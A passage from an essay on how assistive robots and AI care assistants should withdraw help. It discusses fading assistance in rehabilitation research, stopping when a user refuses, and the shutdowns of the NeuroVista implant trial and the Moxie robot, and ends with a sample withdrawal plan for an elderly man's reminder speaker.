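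How fast the robot should reduce its help depends on how fast the person reduces their own effort. In *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007) had ten healthy people walk on a treadmill while a robot pushed the left leg upwards as it swung forwards. The push imitated an impairment, and the walkers had to learn to step normally despite it. The robot could also counteract the push. The researchers minimised the sum of squared error and squared assistance, and derived a rule like the one above, plus a term for the impairment.

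People seem to have a forgetting factor too, since they put in less effort when they are making few mistakes. In Emken and colleagues' solution, the robot's factor is the person's divided by a number greater than 1, so the robot always eases off faster. If the person's factor is 0.9 and the divisor is 1.2, the robot's is 0.75. If the robot eased off more slowly, the person might relax first and leave it doing the work. The researchers also made the robot ignore the ordinary variation between steps, because otherwise it would have kept correcting harmless differences and its help could never have reached zero.

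These walkers were healthy, so the experiment can't show that fading improves recovery. The clinical evidence in the 2009 review is thin. Stroke patients gained more when a robot adjusted its help to their performance, but the comparison group came from older records, and the adjusting robot seems to have used f = 1. In two trials, stroke patients improved more with therapists than with a walking robot, which would make sense if they were idling in the robot. However, some robot-assisted treatments did better than ordinary therapy.

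Taking help away too early can also do harm. Before the reviewers published *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons*, one stroke survivor told their research group, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" The review recommends the minimum help that still lets the patient complete the task.

A care assistant can't copy the rule directly, because missing a target in an exercise is harmless, while missing a heart tablet might put Arthur in hospital. A rule that keeps him slightly short of help would make him miss doses by design. The assistant could instead delay its reminder, staying silent at eight to give him a chance to remember and speaking at half past only if he hadn't opened the pill box. After each good week, it could wait a little longer, up to a limit set by his pharmacist. If his memory doesn't improve, the wait stops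 growing and he still gets his tablets.

### When the person improves or refuses

Fading, or gradually reducing help, suits a person who is getting better, and reablement teams work towards withdrawing help from the first visit. The assistant should reduce help based on what she does rather than a date in a care plan, and restore it quickly after a bad week. She may lose company along with the help, as with the students' visits, so she may need somebody else to talk to before the coaching stops.

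If a person refuses help, the assistant should stop at once instead of fading the help out gradually. An assistant that only cut its prompts from five a day to four after she told it to stop would be disobeying her. The exception is physical help that would be dangerous to interrupt. For example, a robot that is holding her upright has to lower her into a chair before letting go.

The assistant should also tell her what she is giving up, including anything it has been doing for her silently. It can ask whether she wants anyone else to know that it has stopped, and keep her settings for a while in case she changes her mind. It shouldn't make her feel guilty for leaving, as some companion apps do.

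*Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review of the removal of brain and nerve implants, notes that some authors give the patient's own wish as a reason for removal. A person's request to have a speaker taken out of her kitchen is much easier to grant because it doesn't require surgery.

### When the provider stops

Help is hardest to withdraw when the person still needs it and wants to keep it. An Australian woman called Leggett had had epilepsy since birth and, the Miami Herald reports, could not go to the supermarket by herself. In 2010, when she was 49, she joined a trial of an implant that warned people when a seizure was likely, so that they could take medicine or get somewhere safe. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes her as the fourteenth of 15 patients. She felt that she and the device had become one.

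Its maker, a Seattle company called NeuroVista, ran out of money in 2013, and the participants were advised to have their implants removed. Leggett and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy hers. The people in charge were sympathetic and let her keep it as long as they could, but no company would be there to help if the battery ran down or the wound became infected. After surgeons removed it, she went back to guessing from a strange feeling whether to take her medicine, sometimes asking her husband what he thought.

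*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) argues that the removal robbed her of abilities to act that she had gained through the device, and asks whether such cases raise human rights issues. On this view, the removal did more than return her to her condition before 2010, because she had become someone who could plan her day around reliable warnings and then lost that ability.

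Most people in the trial may have felt less strongly. *Embodiment and Estrangement* reports on interviews with six of its patients. Four felt more in control of their daily lives, and only one described feeling fused with the implant. According to *Narrative Devices*, the interviewers concluded that two of the six had experienced a change in their sense of self. But people who didn't feel fused with the implant could still miss its warnings once it was gone, and a provider that planned only for grief would overlook them.

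Companion robots can stop working more suddenly, because many depend on their maker's servers. Embodied, a Californian company, sold a talking robot called Moxie to help children practise social skills. In December 2024 it announced that a funding round had collapsed and that it was closing. Moxie relied on remote computers for conversation, so the robots would stop working, and the company gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children. It later released software that let technically capable owners run the robot from a home computer.

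Rowlands (2026), in *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?*, recommends an article in which the journalist Sara Harrison asks whether AI companion toys for neurodivergent children can deliver what they promise over the long term. No study seems to have measured how children or older adults fared before and after a companion robot shut down. Parents' stories of tearful children are believable, but we can't learn from them how long the distress lasts or whether a warning helps.

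A product can also end slowly. Sony stopped repairing its first Aibo robot dogs in 2014. A firm of former Sony engineers kept some going with parts from others, and a Buddhist temple held funerals for the dogs that supplied the parts. Altoona Mirror's *Sony's dog robot offers companionship* (2026) reports that Aibo is sold out and out of production again. If a robot keeps working for years after the last sale, its owners have time to find a repairer or get used to the idea of losing it. Microsoft published the code of Soundscape, its navigation app for blind people, so that others could build replacements, but this helped users only once somebody had built one.

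### What a withdrawal plan should contain

The person and the provider should agree on a plan for withdrawing help before the assistant arrives, since a company that is running out of money will have little left to spend on one. The part of the plan providers most often control is the notice period. If an assistant cut its remaining help by a tenth each week, about two-thirds would be left after four weeks, and it would take 22 weeks to get down to a tenth. Thirty days' notice is therefore too short for a gentle reduction. A schedule like this also reduces help whether or not the person is managing, so it isn't really fading, and she needs something to replace the help she loses.

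The best evidence that notice helps comes from older people who moved home. In research Schiamberg reviews, they did better when they had more choice about moving and when they could predict what the new place would be like. Those who were prepared for the move, including with information and counselling, also did better. This doesn't prove that notice helps, because people who can choose and prepare for a move may be healthier or better off to begin with. But Schulz's residents also did better when they knew what was coming, and telling someone the date takes almost no effort.

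Replacements that don't need a company to run them are especially useful. *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities* describes a study in which five people with dementia got pictures of how to clean their teeth, coloured cups, magnifying mirrors and a consistent layout. Four became more independent. A picture above the basin can't detect when someone is stuck, but it will still be there if the assistant's maker closes. The person should try the replacement while the assistant is still working, so that if the replacement fails to prompt them to take a tablet, the assistant can still remind them, even if late.

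The plan must also cover the user's death. Sweatman reports that Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is asking older people what should happen to a companion robot and the secrets it holds when its owner dies. "We don't know the answers," Xie said. The same question arises when a robot company is sold, since the buyer may be more interested in the recordings than in the robots.

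For Arthur's speaker, a plan might look like this.

| Part of the plan | What Arthur's could say | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing help | The speaker waits longer before reminding him after each good week | Similar rules for exercise robots, not for reminders at home |
| Restoring help | Two late doses in a week bring back the old timing | Exercise robots increase help after errors, and COACH users improved when it came back |
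| Refusal | The speaker stops at once and asks whether he wants his nurse to know | No trial of different ways to stop |
| Notice | Six months' warning if the service is ending | Studies of moving home, mostly correlational |
| Replacement | A marked pill box, which he tries for a month while the speaker still works | Pictures and coloured cups for five people, but not as a replacement for an assistant |
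| Money and software | A reserve fund pays for the notice period, and others may take over the code | Companies have released code, without measuring how users fared |
| Personal data | He chooses what to delete and who may have the rest | Xie's study is under way |
| Checking afterwards | Somebody calls after a week, a month and three months | Schulz and Hanusa first checked after two years |

A reserve fund is probably the most expensive part, and a small company may object that it would raise prices or keep useful devices off the market. That objection is stronger for a robotic pet than for an assistant that someone relies on to take tablets or avoid seizures. A funder could require a reserve only for assistants that people rely on in this way, and require sellers of devices like the robotic pet to state clearly how long they promise to run the service.

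Research projects would be a good place to test the rest. The grant for robots like Brian Marquis's lasts five years, so the researchers know roughly when support will end. They could randomly assign some households to a long overlap with a replacement and others to ordinary notice, then compare how people eat, wash and feel over the following months. Every household would need some replacement for help that keeps a person safe. Brenda should also have a say in the plan, because she would have to take over the prompts.
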